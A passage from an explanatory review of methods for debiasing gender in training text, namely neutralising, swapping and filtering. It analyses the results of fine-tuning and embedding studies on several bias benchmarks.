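| Gender, average of four qualities | −0.0098 (−0.0208 to 0.0004) | −0.0281 (−0.0398 to −0.0175) |
| Gender, overall difference | −0.0242 (−0.0379 to −0.0106) | −0.0258 (−0.0395 to −0.0137) |
| Age, average of four qualities | −0.0163 (−0.0225 to −0.0104) | −0.0161 (−0.0234 to −0.0090) |
| Age, overall difference | −0.0187 (−0.0278 to −0.0096) | −0.0157 (−0.0254 to −0.0056) |

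The ratings from both raters fell in every row, and seven of the eight intervals exclude zero. The reductions are very small on a scale from 0 to 3, partly because the program changed only 149 of the 660 gender pairs and Islam kept the unchanged pairs in the average. Among the changed pairs alone, Gemma's overall rating fell by 0.114, compared with 0.024 across all pairs, but the edits in those pairs had already passed DeepSeek's test. A study of a corpus should likewise count all its documents, including those the rewriter left unchanged.

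The two raters often rated the same pair differently. They gave the same rating in 25% to 69% of cases, depending on the quality, and Olmo's average was up to 0.78 higher than Gemma's. That difference is many times larger than the effect of the edits, so Islam compared each rater only with itself. The same precaution makes sense for word lists. Scoring the original text with one list and the rewritten text with another would mix the effect of the rewrite with the difference between the lists. Using each list on both versions avoids this and shows whether the lists show the same change.

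Islam also accounted for clustering. The age pairs came from 330 sets of four messages, and each message appeared in three pairs, so Islam resampled whole sets rather than individual pairs.

There is much less evidence from human ratings. One person rated 160 pairs, and their ratings correlated weakly to modestly with the models' ratings (0.21 to 0.35). Eight pairs appeared twice without the person knowing, and only 54% of the repeated ratings were identical. Other people might therefore disagree with the models about whether the messages became more alike. The low consistency is also a reason to have more than one person check a sample of rewrites.

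The DR score can improve in misleading ways, as the example with "bloke" shows. Counting with a second word list that contains "bloke" would reveal this. The score may still be harder to improve misleadingly than the index was, because counting "he" and "she" is simpler than judging tone.

### A specimen report

The results of a before-and-after comparison can fit into one table and a paragraph. The corpus in this example is invented and consists of 20,000 news articles with 10 million tokens:

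| | Original | Neutral rewrite | Control rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male mentions | 84,000 | 30,000 | 83,900 |
| Male pronouns among them | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Female mentions | 36,000 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| Female pronouns among them | 17,000 | 500 | 17,000 |
| Neutral terms | 150,000 | 221,000 | 150,000 |
| Male share of gendered mentions | 70.0% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| DR score, equal shares as reference | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.200 |

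> The researchers finalized the word list for counting mentions before rewriting and compiled it separately from the rewriter's list. The rewriter removed 64% of male mentions and 50% of female mentions, most of them pronouns. Men still account for most gendered mentions, but their share fell by 7.5 percentage points (95% interval: 6.9 to 8.1, from 10,000 resamples of whole articles). Neutral terms rose by 71,000, close to the 72,000 gendered terms removed. The control rewrite did not change the score. Two people checked 400 changed sentences and judged 376 correct (94%, interval: 91% to 96%). Most of the errors were verbs that did not agree with "they".

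## Swapping or filtering when equal counts are the goal

Gender swapping can make male and female mentions equal because each swap moves a mention from one group to the other. In the Small Heap, 178,391 swaps from male to female would make the counts equal. Görge and colleagues tried two ways of making such swaps, while a team in Munich balanced a newspaper archive by removing articles.

### Random swapping and checked swapping

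Both swapping programs worked only from the larger group to the smaller one, and replaced the original sentence with the new one. Both skipped 13,452 sentences that an earlier step had marked for removal because they contained strong stereotypes.

The simpler program swapped at random, with a probability of 50%. The more careful one worked in four steps:

1. It skipped any sentence that contained a year from 1000 to 2029 or one of 34 words and phrases linked to politics or history, such as "senator", "election", "war" and "died".
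2. It estimated how many of the remaining sentences had to change to bring the score close to zero.
3. It chose a replacement for each term. In 80% of cases a language model picked the most natural word from the list, and in the other 20% the program picked one at random for variety.
4. It asked a language model whether the new sentence was grammatical and factually correct, and discarded the swap if the answer was no.

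One person then judged 100 sentences from each program:

| Version of the corpus | Sentences changed | DR score | Decisions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Heap | None | 0.216 | – |
| Small Heap Neutral | Not reported | 0.145 | Not reported |
| Random swapping | 189,667 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Checked swapping | 80,279 | 0.080 | 77% |

Both swapping programs scored lower than neutralisation. Checked swapping scored lowest, although it changed fewer than half as many sentences as random swapping.

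The checks clearly improved quality. Even allowing for samples of only 100, the true approval rate is plausibly 31% to 50% for random swapping and 68% to 84% for checked swapping. But the person also approved decisions to leave a sentence alone when swapping would have damaged it. Görge and colleagues did not report how many of the 100 sentences contained a swap, so the share of the 80,279 changed sentences that are correct could be well below 77%.

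### Why random swapping probably overshot

Görge and colleagues did not say which gender had more mentions after swapping. Their published counts suggest that random swapping overcorrected, leaving more female mentions than male ones.

If a program makes S swaps from male to female, the new score is

DR = |0.2155 − S / 827,704|

The score falls to zero at 178,391 swaps and then rises again. Random swapping changed 189,667 sentences. If the program replaced at least one male term in each, it made at least 189,667 swaps, more than balance required.

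The score supports the same conclusion. A score of 0.121 means that the male share was either 62.1% or 37.9%. Reaching 62.1% would have taken only about 78,000 swaps, or fewer than one for every two changed sentences, which is impossible if every changed sentence contained a swap. Reaching 37.9% would have taken about 279,000 swaps, or 1.5 per changed sentence, which is plausible because sentences with gendered terms contain 1.6 of them on average.

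The same reasoning suggests that checked swapping made too few swaps to equalize the counts. Its score of 0.080 is consistent with either 112,000 swaps, which would leave a male majority, or 245,000, which would leave a female one. The first figure implies 1.4 swaps per changed sentence and the second 3.0, and 1.4 is far more likely.

| Male terms changed to female | Male share | DR score | Majority | Probable match |
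|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6% | 0.216 | Male | Original Small Heap |
| 112,000 | 58.0% | 0.080 | Male | Checked swapping |
| 178,391 | 50.0% | 0 | Neither | – |
| 279,000 | 37.9% | 0.121 | Female | Random swapping |
| 296,000 (half of all male terms) | 35.8% | 0.142 | Female | – |

This inference rests on two assumptions. One is that the random program swapped only from male to female, as Görge and colleagues describe. The numbers support this, because a program that swapped in both directions with a probability of 50% would have changed about 248,000 of the 496,206 available sentences, and its score would have been close to zero.

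The other assumption is that removing stereotyped sentences took few mentions out of the corpus. For men to have kept a 62.1% majority after 189,667 swaps, the 13,452 removed sentences must have contained about 179,000 female mentions and no male ones. An average of 13 female mentions per sentence is not credible. A female majority also fits the behaviour of the three models trained on the randomly swapped text, which all completed sentences about stereotypically male jobs with female terms more often than male ones.

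The overshoot follows from the choice of 50%. If a program changes half of the male terms to female ones, the female total becomes the original female mentions plus half of the male ones. This is always more than the half that stay male, unless the corpus had no female mentions to begin with. A probability of 50% suits a program that swaps in both directions. For one-way swapping, the right probability is

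(M − F) / (2 × M)

where M and F are the numbers of male and female mentions. For the Small Heap this gives 30%.

Random swapping lowered the score from 0.216 to 0.121, probably by replacing the male majority with a female one. A reader who didn't know the direction of the imbalance would naturally conclude that the male majority had shrunk by 44%. The scores of the two swapped versions differ by only 0.041, but their male shares probably differ by 20 percentage points.

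### False statements in swapped text

Swapping avoids some of the problems of singular "they". "He is" becomes "she is", so the verb does not change, and the reader can still tell that the sentence is about one person. Swapping also makes women more visible instead of less.

The main drawback of swapping is that it can make true sentences false. In one sentence from the Small Heap, "a billionaire tech investor says he has enough backing" to put a plan to split California into six states on the ballot. Both programs changed "he" to "she". Using "they" would have removed the investor's gender but kept the sentence true. In another example, a man named Jackson, speaking on camera, calls a friend "brother". Both programs changed the word to "sister", which altered both the quotation and the friend's gender.

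The checks missed these errors for understandable reasons. The sentence about California is political, but "ballot" is not among the 34 words and the sentence contains no year. The language model that checked the result could recognise "The man is pregnant" as wrong from general knowledge, but it was given only the two versions of one sentence and could not look up who the investor was. The instructions also encouraged such swaps with an example that presented a sentence about a woman in a television photograph as valid after "celebrity boyfriend" had become "celebrity girlfriend".

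The keyword filter also skips sentences that could safely be swapped. For example, it would skip "The club president forgot his keys" because of "president". The program can never swap "congressman", although it is on the list of male terms, because it is also a keyword. Men probably outnumber women in political and historical sentences, so skipping these sentences may partly explain why checked swapping did not reach balance.

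Swapping one sentence at a time can also make an article inconsistent. If an article refers to the same man in ten sentences, a program that processes each sentence separately can change "he" to "she" in five of them and leave the rest unchanged. Personal names stay the same because they are not on the list, so "she" may refer to "John" halfway through a paragraph. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that working on single sentences can miss the context of the document.

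One-way swapping can also strengthen a stereotyped association. Suppose a corpus has 100 mentions of nurses, 90 of them female, and 300 mentions of engineers, 30 of them female. Changing half of the male terms to female ones raises the share of women among engineers from 10% to 55%. But it also raises their share among nurses from 90% to 95%, removing 5 of the 10 mentions that contradicted the stereotype. A program could avoid this by swapping in both directions within each occupation.

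Even so, gender is one of the easier attributes to swap. Görge and colleagues note that many sentences contain a gendered pronoun even when gender is irrelevant to the subject, as in "The engineer said she would review the code." Writers rarely mention age or religion unless it matters. The human checker approved only 23% of the random program's decisions for age and 6% for religion. In one case, the random program renamed a Lutheran credit union after a Hindu group, and the checked version made it Jewish. Checked swapping produced fewer errors but changed so little that it lowered the scores by only 6% for age and 7% for religion.

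### Counting people in a German newspaper

Removing texts introduces no false statements, because the remaining sentences are unchanged. The most detailed example comes from the *taz*, a left-leaning daily newspaper based in Berlin. For *taz2024full*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) collected 1.8 million of its articles from 1980 to 2024 and counted both the people in them and the mentions.

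The number of mentions and the number of people mentioned can differ in gender balance. If an article mentions one man ten times and ten women once each, men and women have equal mentions, but there are ten times as many women as men.

The program counted people in four steps:

1. It found personal names and general words for people, such as "mother" and "man".
2. It grouped names that share a part, so that a full name and a later surname counted as one person.
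3. It linked pronouns to each person.
4. It classified the person as a woman or a man according to the pronoun the article mainly used.

This method includes personal names, which Görge and colleagues left out, but it excludes everyone without a linked pronoun and counts a person again in each new article. Urchs and colleagues looked for newer German pronouns for non-binary people and found them in only five texts, so they used two groups.

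The third step is difficult in German because "sie" can mean "she" or "they". The program seems to have confused the two meanings in one of the team's examples, where it treats "Eppelmann, Heitmann und andere" (Eppelmann, Heitmann and others) as female, although Rainer Eppelmann and Steffen Heitmann are male politicians. If the program often mistakes groups for women, the newspaper's real imbalance is larger than the measured one. Urchs and colleagues acknowledge that programs link pronouns less accurately in German.

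Men outnumbered women in every decade. In 2004, the year with the most counted people, the program found 16,057 men and 7,523 women, so 68% were men. The gap had narrowed by 2023, but its size depends on the version of the program. The team published one report for that year with the corpus and another with its later study on balancing:

| Counts for 2023 | Report with the corpus | Report with the balancing study |
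|---|---|---|
| Articles covered | 26,357 | 10,019 |
| Men | 9,088 | 9,194 |
| Women | 8,073 | 6,892 |
| Male share of people | 53.0% | 57.2% |
| Male share of mentions | 54.7% | 61.2% |

The balancing study does not make clear whether its report describes the articles before or after balancing. But removing articles cannot explain the difference, because the later report contains more men, so changes to the program are a more likely cause. In both reports, men have a larger share of mentions than of people, which means articles refer to the average man more often than to the average woman. Balancing the number of people would therefore not fully balance the mentions.

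### Removing articles to balance the newspaper

In the later study, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play in the Newsroom*, removed articles in two stages. They first looked for articles that treated women and men differently in at least two of four ways:

- the tone of the sentences about them
- how often they were the subject of a sentence rather than the object
- how often the article quoted them directly instead of paraphrasing them
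- how often it used their names instead of pronouns

Only 20 articles met this condition. The program then removed the articles that contributed most to the overall imbalance, one at a time, until the ratio of women to men was between 0.75 and 1.25 for both people and mentions.

This target is looser than equality. At its lower limit, a ratio of 0.75, men make up 57.1% of the total, which corresponds to a DR score of 0.071. Men are then 33% more frequent than women, although Urchs and colleagues describe the range as allowing either gender to be up to 25% more frequent. They did not publish totals for the whole corpus before and after balancing, so readers cannot calculate the DR score for either. Their graphs show the shares of women and men moving close to parity.

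The second stage removed about 17,800 articles, or 1% of the corpus. These contained 35,995 men, 190,192 mentions of men and no women. The loss is larger than 1% suggests, because many articles contain nobody the program can count. The balance improved only because the corpus now contains fewer men, while the number of women stayed the same.

Whether an article is removed also depends on its subject. One removed article, a report on the football club Eintracht Frankfurt, names only men. An archive balanced this way will have less about men's football, and probably less about other fields in which the newspaper wrote mainly about men. Urchs and colleagues acknowledge that removing articles reduces the diversity of the corpus and may eliminate valuable content.

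Some differences between women and men became smaller after the removal but did not disappear:

| Difference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects of sentences | Men ahead by about 30 percentage points | Men ahead by about 5 points |
| Direct quotation | Men quoted more often | Smaller gap |
| Tone | Slightly more negative for women | Still slightly more negative for women |

The improvement in the first two rows may have little to do with how the newspaper treats women. If articles mention men more often, men will also be the subjects of more sentences and the source of more quotations. In the 2023 report from the balancing study, men account for 61.2% of mentions and almost the same share of subjects, 61.9%. When women are either the subject or the object, they are the subject 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for men. Direct quotations make up 72.0% of quotations from women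 and 71.5% of those from men. At least in that year, most of the gap came from the number of mentions, so removing articles about men was bound to shrink it. Tone does not depend on the number of mentions in this way, which may be why the difference in tone remained.

The test for subjects and objects can also flag an article because it mentions no women, rather than because of how it treats them. For each gender, the program adds one to the number of subjects and one to the number of objects, then divides the subject total by the object total. An article without women therefore gets a ratio of 1 for women. If it has one man as a subject and none as an object, the ratio for men is 2. The difference of 1 is above the limit of 0.5, so the program flags the article for unequal treatment. The report on Eintracht Frankfurt is one of the team's examples of this flag.

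### When to neutralise, swap or filter

Neutralising suits text in which gender is irrelevant or unknown, such as rules, job advertisements and general statements about doctors or drivers. It is a poor way to equalise mentions of women and men, because the final counts depend on which gendered terms remain.

Swapping suits text about invented or unidentified people, such as stories, textbook exercises and example sentences, because it won't falsify facts about a real person. The editor can also choose how many swaps to make to reach equal counts. The program should change a person's gender throughout the text, which requires linking names to pronouns, as Urchs and colleagues did. Swapping is unsuitable for news, biographies and history, because a program that processes one sentence at a time cannot identify which statements would become false.

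Filtering suits large factual collections in which accuracy matters and some text can be deleted. The greater the imbalance, the more text an editor must remove. To balance the Small Heap by deletion alone, an editor would have to remove 60% of its male mentions, and removing whole articles would also take out some female mentions and much text that mentions nobody. If the editor can find more articles about women, adding them is better because it raises the number of female mentions without deleting anything or changing what a text reports.

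An editor can also combine these operations in a mixed corpus, for example by neutralising general statements, swapping the gender of characters in fiction and adding biographies of women. Neutralising changes the number of swaps needed for balance, so the editor should neutralise first, then count again before deciding how many terms to swap.

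## Testing models trained on neutralised text

A model trained on text with a lower DR score may still treat women and men differently, because models do not simply copy the frequencies in their training text. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) shows this for speech translation programs. The study checked whether the programs translated each term with the gender that was more common for it in the training text. None of them matched the training text closely term by term, although the overall surplus of masculine forms did influence their choices.

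To find out how neutralising text affects a model, researchers have to train one on the rewritten text and test it. They have trained new models on rewritten text alone and have also fine-tuned existing models on it.

### Word embeddings trained from scratch

In their 2024 embedding study, Bartl and Leavy trained one set of word embeddings on a corpus of about 250 million tokens and another on a gender-neutral version of it. Each set's information about gender came only from its own corpus, so no earlier training could hide the effect of the rewrite.

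They compared the models with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether one group of words is closer to male words and another group closer to female words. For professions, it works in three steps:

1. Take each profession's average similarity to a list of male words and subtract its average similarity to a list of female words. If "engineer" scores 0.30 with the male words and 0.20 with the female ones, its association is 0.10.
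2. Add up the associations of the stereotypically male professions and subtract those of the stereotypically female ones. The result is the test statistic, and zero means no difference between the groups.
3. Divide the difference between the two groups' average associations by the standard deviation across all the professions. The result is the effect size, which runs from −2 to 2 and shows how cleanly the two groups separate.

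| What the test compares | Statistic, original text | Statistic, neutral text | Effect size, original text | Effect size, neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, with career and family words | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Stereotypically male and female professions | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
| Computer science and childcare | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1.87 | 1.18 |
| Maths and arts | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.37 | 1.51 |
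| Science and arts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Flowers and insects, with pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 1.44 |

All five gender statistics fell, by between 5% and 22%. The test of careers and family uses first names, which the rewriter did not change. The names probably lost some of their associations because the pronouns near them had become "they".

The test in the last row does not involve gender, but its statistic also fell, by 7%. The statistics evidently shift a little whenever the training text changes, so the 5% fall for science and arts is not evidence of less bias. The falls of 17% for careers and 22% for professions are much larger. But Bartl and Leavy trained only one model on each version of the corpus, so their results do not show how much the statistics would vary between training runs.

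The effect sizes are less encouraging, as they hardly changed for careers and professions and rose for maths and science. An effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of the associations, so it can rise while the statistic falls. In the maths and science tests, the spread shrank by about a fifth, more than the difference did. The words became less gendered overall, but the maths and science words separated more cleanly from the arts words.

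Bartl and Leavy also tested whether a classifier could still recover gender from the embeddings. They took the 500 words most strongly associated with men in the original model and the 500 most strongly associated with women, and trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart. It classified 98% of the words correctly with the original embeddings and 96% with the neutral ones, while guessing would give 50%. Neutralising had therefore removed very little of the information about which words were "male" and which "female". This is plausible, since the rewritten corpus still contained names, family words and the topics that writers associate with each gender.

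The comparison method, hard debiasing, edits the finished embeddings so that neutral words are equally close to both words in a pair such as "grandfather" and "grandmother". It brought four of the five gender statistics on the association test to about zero and the one for professions to 0.19, far lower than neutralising did. But it left gender easier to recover. When a program sorted the words into two clusters without being told the groups, its accuracy rose from 66% to 93% after hard debiasing, while it fell slightly to 64% after neutralising.

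Neutralising had one clear drawback. The rewriter had replaced "he" and "she", so the new model had no vectors for them, and a program using it would have to ignore both words in any text it processed. The usual WEAT word lists for maths and science include these pronouns. Bartl and Leavy say that their measurements do not depend on the pronouns, but unless they removed them from both tests, they compared the two models on slightly different lists. Otherwise the embeddings were about as good as before, and their scores on two standard word-similarity tests dropped by at most 0.01.

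### Early fine-tuning studies

Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so most researchers fine-tune an existing one. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, reported that fine-tuning BERT on as few as ten edited examples could reduce its bias. They selected the passages from a Wikipedia collection in which BERT most strongly preferred one gender, then edited the gendered words. The ten passages contained 191 such words on average, so they were much longer than single sentences.

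The team compared neutral words, such as "they" for "he", with phrases that name both genders, such as "he or she". Only the neutral words count as neutralisation.

The models were tested for bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both tests give the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotyped wording, and the ideal score is 50%. StereoSet also includes a language modelling score, the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one.

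| Further training of BERT | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 60.3 | 84.2 |
| 10 examples with neutral words | 55.5 | 60.3 | 84.0 |
| 100 examples with neutral words | 56.5 | 60.8 | 83.6 |
| 10 examples with "he or she" phrases | 54.6 | 59.4 | 80.3 |
| 100 examples with "he or she" phrases | 54.5 | 58.0 | 78.7 |
| Dropout, without gender edits | 56.0 | 60.5 | 83.8 |

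The phrases reduced both bias scores but made BERT worse at choosing meaningful words. Neutral words harmed this ability less but improved only the CrowS-Pairs score, and 100 examples helped less than ten.

Even that improvement may have had little to do with gender. The last row shows dropout, a comparison method that randomly switches off parts of the network during further training and involves no gender edits. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score about as much as neutral words did. The results also varied between runs. In one set of three runs with ten "he or she" examples, the standard deviation was 3.1 points, larger than the 2.7-point improvement in the table.

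In their 2024 fine-tuning study, Bartl and Leavy used much more text, the 514,000 tokens of the Tiny Heap, and three models. GPT-2 and PHI-1.5 predict the next word, while RoBERTa fills gaps. They used two tests besides CrowS-Pairs:

- RedditBias uses pairs of sentences such as "his mom is seriously devoted to cleaning" and the same sentence with "dad". It measures which version the model finds more surprising, and a negative score indicates a stereotyped preference.
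- HONEST gives the percentage of a model's sentence completions that contain words from a list of hurtful terms.

The table shows the scores before fine-tuning and after three passes through the text with neutral nouns and pronouns:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50%) | RedditBias (ideal 0) | HONEST (ideal 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.9% to 54.2% | −1.28 to −1.54 | 14.0% to 12.4% |
| PHI-1.5 | 55.7% to 51.9% | −1.83 to −2.71 | 7.9% to 9.3% |
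| RoBERTa | 60.2% to 49.0% | −0.50 to 0.22 | 3.5% to 2.8% |

Every model's CrowS-Pairs score improved, by the equivalent of 7 of the test's 262 gender pairs for GPT-2, 10 for PHI-1.5 and 29 for RoBERTa. In several cases the other two tests did not show an improvement, and PHI-1.5 became worse on both. After one training pass instead of three, RoBERTa's RedditBias score was −2.62, much worse than before fine-tuning.

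Replacing only the nouns gave almost the same CrowS-Pairs scores for GPT-2 (54.6%) and PHI-1.5 (51.9%), even though pronouns are far more common. This also suggests that the improvement may not depend on how many gendered terms the rewriter removes.

### Why fine-tuning on the original text is the needed control

Bartl and Leavy compared their fine-tuned models only with the same models before fine-tuning, so their results cannot separate the effect of neutral wording from the effect of the extra training. For instance, a model trained further on news and Wikipedia adapts to their style and may then assign equally low probabilities to both versions of an informal sentence in a bias test.

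A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the original text, serves as a control. Because both copies receive extra training on similar material, a difference between them is more likely to come from the rewrite. Görge and colleagues found that most earlier studies lacked this control, which they included in their December 2025 experiment.

The RedditBias results for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model with 8 billion parameters, show how much a control matters. The model scored −4.75 before fine-tuning, −1.47 after fine-tuning on Small Heap Neutral, and −1.16 after fine-tuning on the original Small Heap. The extra training alone was enough to explain the improvement, since the original text reduced the bias by 76% and the neutral text by 69%. Without the control, the 69% reduction would have seemed to come from neutralising.

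### Original and neutral text in three language models

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. They trained each model on its fine-tuning text ten times over.

They used the three tests from the earlier study and added three more:

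- BBQ asks questions that the text does not answer. For example, a passage might mention a man and a woman leaving a maths exam and ask which of them is bad at maths. The score measures how far the model's answers lean towards the stereotype, and zero means no lean.
- The occupation test, which the team designed, has models complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a". It covers ten stereotypically female jobs and ten stereotypically male ones, with 100 completions for each. The DR formula then scores the gendered terms in the completions.
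- HellaSwag has a model choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. It measures general ability, so a higher score is better.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B were mixed. In the occupation rows, "f" means that female terms were in the majority and "m" that male terms were:

| Test | Ideal | Before fine-tuning | After original text | After neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.641 |
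| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.155 |
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.47 |
| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.146 |
| Occupations, stereotypically female | 0 | 0.211 (f) | 0.100 (f) | 0.054 (f) |
| Occupations, stereotypically male | 0 | 0.290 (m) | 0.304 (m) | 0.269 (m) |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.600 | 0.536 | 0.549 |

The model trained on neutral text did worse than the control on all four standard bias tests but better on both parts of the occupation test. Both fine-tuned models lost some general ability, though the one trained on neutral text lost slightly less.

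The difference on CrowS-Pairs is small. The published scores are consistent with a test of 320 pairs, in which case the difference between the two versions would be 12 pairs. The team trained each version only once, so another run might change the result. The difference on BBQ is larger, but the scoring program recognises an answer only if its wording matches one of the listed options. A model that learned to phrase its answers differently could get a different score without being more or less biased.

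The other two models did not follow the same pattern. The table shows whether neutral text brought each score closer to the ideal than the original text did:

| Test | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | Worse (0.513 to 0.550) | Better (0.644 to 0.625) | Worse (0.603 to 0.641) |
| BBQ | Worse (0.002 to 0.196) | Better (0.065 to −0.049) | Worse (0.016 to 0.155) |
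| RedditBias | Better (−1.17 to −1.00) | Worse (−0.80 to −0.99) | Worse (−1.16 to −1.47) |
| HONEST | Better (0.182 to 0.132) | Worse (0.146 to 0.214) | Worse (0.124 to 0.146) |
| Occupations, stereotypically female | Worse (0.345 to 0.359) | Better (0.221 to 0.163) | Better (0.100 to 0.054) |
| Occupations, stereotypically male | Better (0.206 to 0.043) | Better (0.310 to 0.278) | Better (0.304 to 0.269) |

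Training on neutral text gave better scores in nine of the 18 comparisons and worse scores in the other nine. Only the scores for stereotypically male jobs improved in all three models. The standard tests show no sign that a lower DR score in the training text reliably produces a less biased model.

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned the control model only on sentences from the Small Heap that contain gendered terms, to match the size of their swapped versions. They do not say whether they selected the same sentences from Small Heap Neutral. If they used all of it, the models differed in the amount and content of their training text as well as in its wording.

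### What the occupation test shows

The occupation scores are easier to interpret as percentages. The table gives the female share of the gendered terms in the completions for all five versions of each model, with stereotypically female jobs first and stereotypically male jobs second:

| Version | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.0% and 35.7% | 72.7% and 24.8% | 71.1% and 21.0% |
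| Original text | 84.5% and 29.4% | 72.1% and 19.0% | 60.0% and 19.6% |
| Neutral text | 85.9% and 45.7% | 66.3% and 22.2% | 55.4% and 23.1% |
| Random swapping | 98.5% and 84.5% | 87.9% and 58.8% | 84.9% and 63.8% |
| Checked swapping | 94.9% and 64.6% | 87.0% and 50.8% | 74.5% and 47.4% |

The difference between the two percentages in a cell measures the stereotyped association. A model that ignored the job would give the same female share for nurses as for engineers, whether that share was 30% or 70%. Training on neutral text instead of the original narrowed the difference from 55 to 40 percentage points for Qwen3, from 53 to 44 for Llama 3.2 and from 40 to 32 for Llama 3.1.

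This is the best evidence in the experiment that neutralising weakened a stereotype, because all three models changed in the same direction. But the effect is modest, and the models still associated the jobs strongly with gender. If every completion contained exactly one gendered term, each percentage would have a margin of error of two to three points either way. The true margin is probably larger, because some completions will have contained no gendered term and 100 completions of the same sentence tend to resemble one another.

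The test also ignores neutral completions. If a model trained on neutral text wrote "The nurse is a person who cares for patients", the program would find no gendered term and leave the sentence out. Neutral training might have made the models mention gender less often, which would be closer to its purpose. The published scores cannot show this, because the team did not report how many completions contained a gendered term.

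### Overcorrection after swapping

Swapping had a much stronger effect on the occupation test, but it mainly moved the models towards female terms. After random swapping, all three models used more female than male terms even for stereotypically male jobs. Female terms also became more common for nurses, secretaries and other jobs the models already associated with women. For those jobs, Llama 3.1's share of female terms rose from 60% with the original text to 85%.

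Görge and colleagues call this overcorrection. Because the programs swapped only from male to female, the fine-tuning text contained more women in every kind of job but no additional men in stereotypically female ones. The programs also removed strongly stereotyped sentences, but the team argues that omitting a stereotype from a small fine-tuning text is not enough to remove it from a model, which must be trained on examples that contradict it.

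Checked swapping came close to equal shares for stereotypically male jobs in the two Llama models, at 50.8% and 47.4% female. The scores for nurses and secretaries show that it did this partly by making women more likely across jobs. Testing only engineers, lawyers and mechanics would have missed this and made the method look almost perfect.

The occupation results also show that a model's output only loosely follows the counts of male and female mentions in its fine-tuning text. Qwen3 used mostly female terms for both groups of jobs after training on the text from checked swapping, even though that text probably still had more male than female mentions.

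Plain swapping can also harm a model's general language ability. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this by having a large language model write additional context for the swapped sentences, so that they look more like the model's original training text. A filter then removes content the large model was uncertain about. The study reports lower bias in five kinds of model, along with better language modelling.

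### Why fine-tuning has inconsistent effects

One likely reason that fine-tuning has a limited effect is the small amount of text used. Llama 3 models were pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. Görge and colleagues report a fine-tuning set of 18.7 million tokens, or about one for every 800,000 used in pretraining. Even ten passes through this set can do little to replace what the model has already learned about nurses and engineers. More training won't necessarily solve the problem, because it can also make a model forget useful knowledge.

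A neutral sentence such as "The engineer finished their report" neither supports nor contradicts the belief that engineers are men, so a model trained on such sentences may keep its old preference when it has to choose between "his" and "her". Most bias tests require that choice, because they compare a male version of a sentence with a female one.

The tests also measure different things. HONEST counts hurtful words, so a model can improve its score by becoming more polite to everyone. CrowS-Pairs compares the likelihood of two sentences, and BBQ scores answers to questions. Earlier research had found that such measures often disagree. Bartl and Leavy found the same, as did Görge and colleagues. A researcher who used only one test could have reported either success or failure with the same model, depending on the test.

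### A classifier trained on rewritten biographies

*GenWriter* (Soundararajan and Delany, 2025) shows a clearer improvement on a narrower task, predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. Soundararajan and Delany rewrote biographies of nurses and surgeons and used them to train a BERT-based classifier. Classifiers of this kind often mistake female surgeons for nurses and male nurses for surgeons.

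GenWriter does not neutralise text in the sense used here. It keeps names and pronouns and changes subtler differences in how people write about women and men. It does so in four steps:

1. It replaces the details in each sentence, such as names, places and dates, with placeholders.
2. It searches a collection of 500 other biographies for the most similar sentence about someone of the opposite gender.
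3. If that sentence is similar enough, it takes the place of the original. Otherwise the original stays.
4. GPT-4o fills in the placeholders with facts from the original biography.

"She is rated highly by her patients", a sentence about a surgeon, became "Patients rated her highly", followed by a placeholder for the number of stars. The word "her" still identifies the surgeon as a woman, so the number of male and female mentions may hardly change.

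Soundararajan and Delany trained the classifier on 300 biographies and tested it on 9,764 others. For each occupation, they subtracted the percentage of women it classified correctly from the percentage of men:

| Training text | Gap for nurses | Gap for surgeons | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | −9 points | 8 points | 89.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o alone | −5 points | 7 points | 85.1% |
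| Rewritten by GenWriter | −1 point | 3 points | 89.2% |

GenWriter reduced the gap by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons with almost no loss of accuracy. The test included 627 female surgeons. With a gap of eight points, the classifier missed about 50 more of them than it would have at the men's rate, and with a gap of three points, about 19 more. The percentage reductions are approximate because the published gaps have only two decimal places. Rounding alone would allow a reduction of anywhere from 82% to 95% for nurses and from 53% to 71% for surgeons.

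GPT-4o did much worse on its own. The researchers asked it to rewrite each biography as someone of the opposite gender would, but it often added words such as "skilled" and "dedicated", which can carry gender associations.

Rewriting the training text may affect a classifier more than a general language model because the classifier learns only one decision, and learns it from the training biographies themselves. BERT had earlier training, but not in telling nurses from surgeons, so the rewritten text did not have to change a distinction it had already learned. Llama, by contrast, had already been trained to complete many sentences about nurses before Görge and colleagues fine-tuned it.

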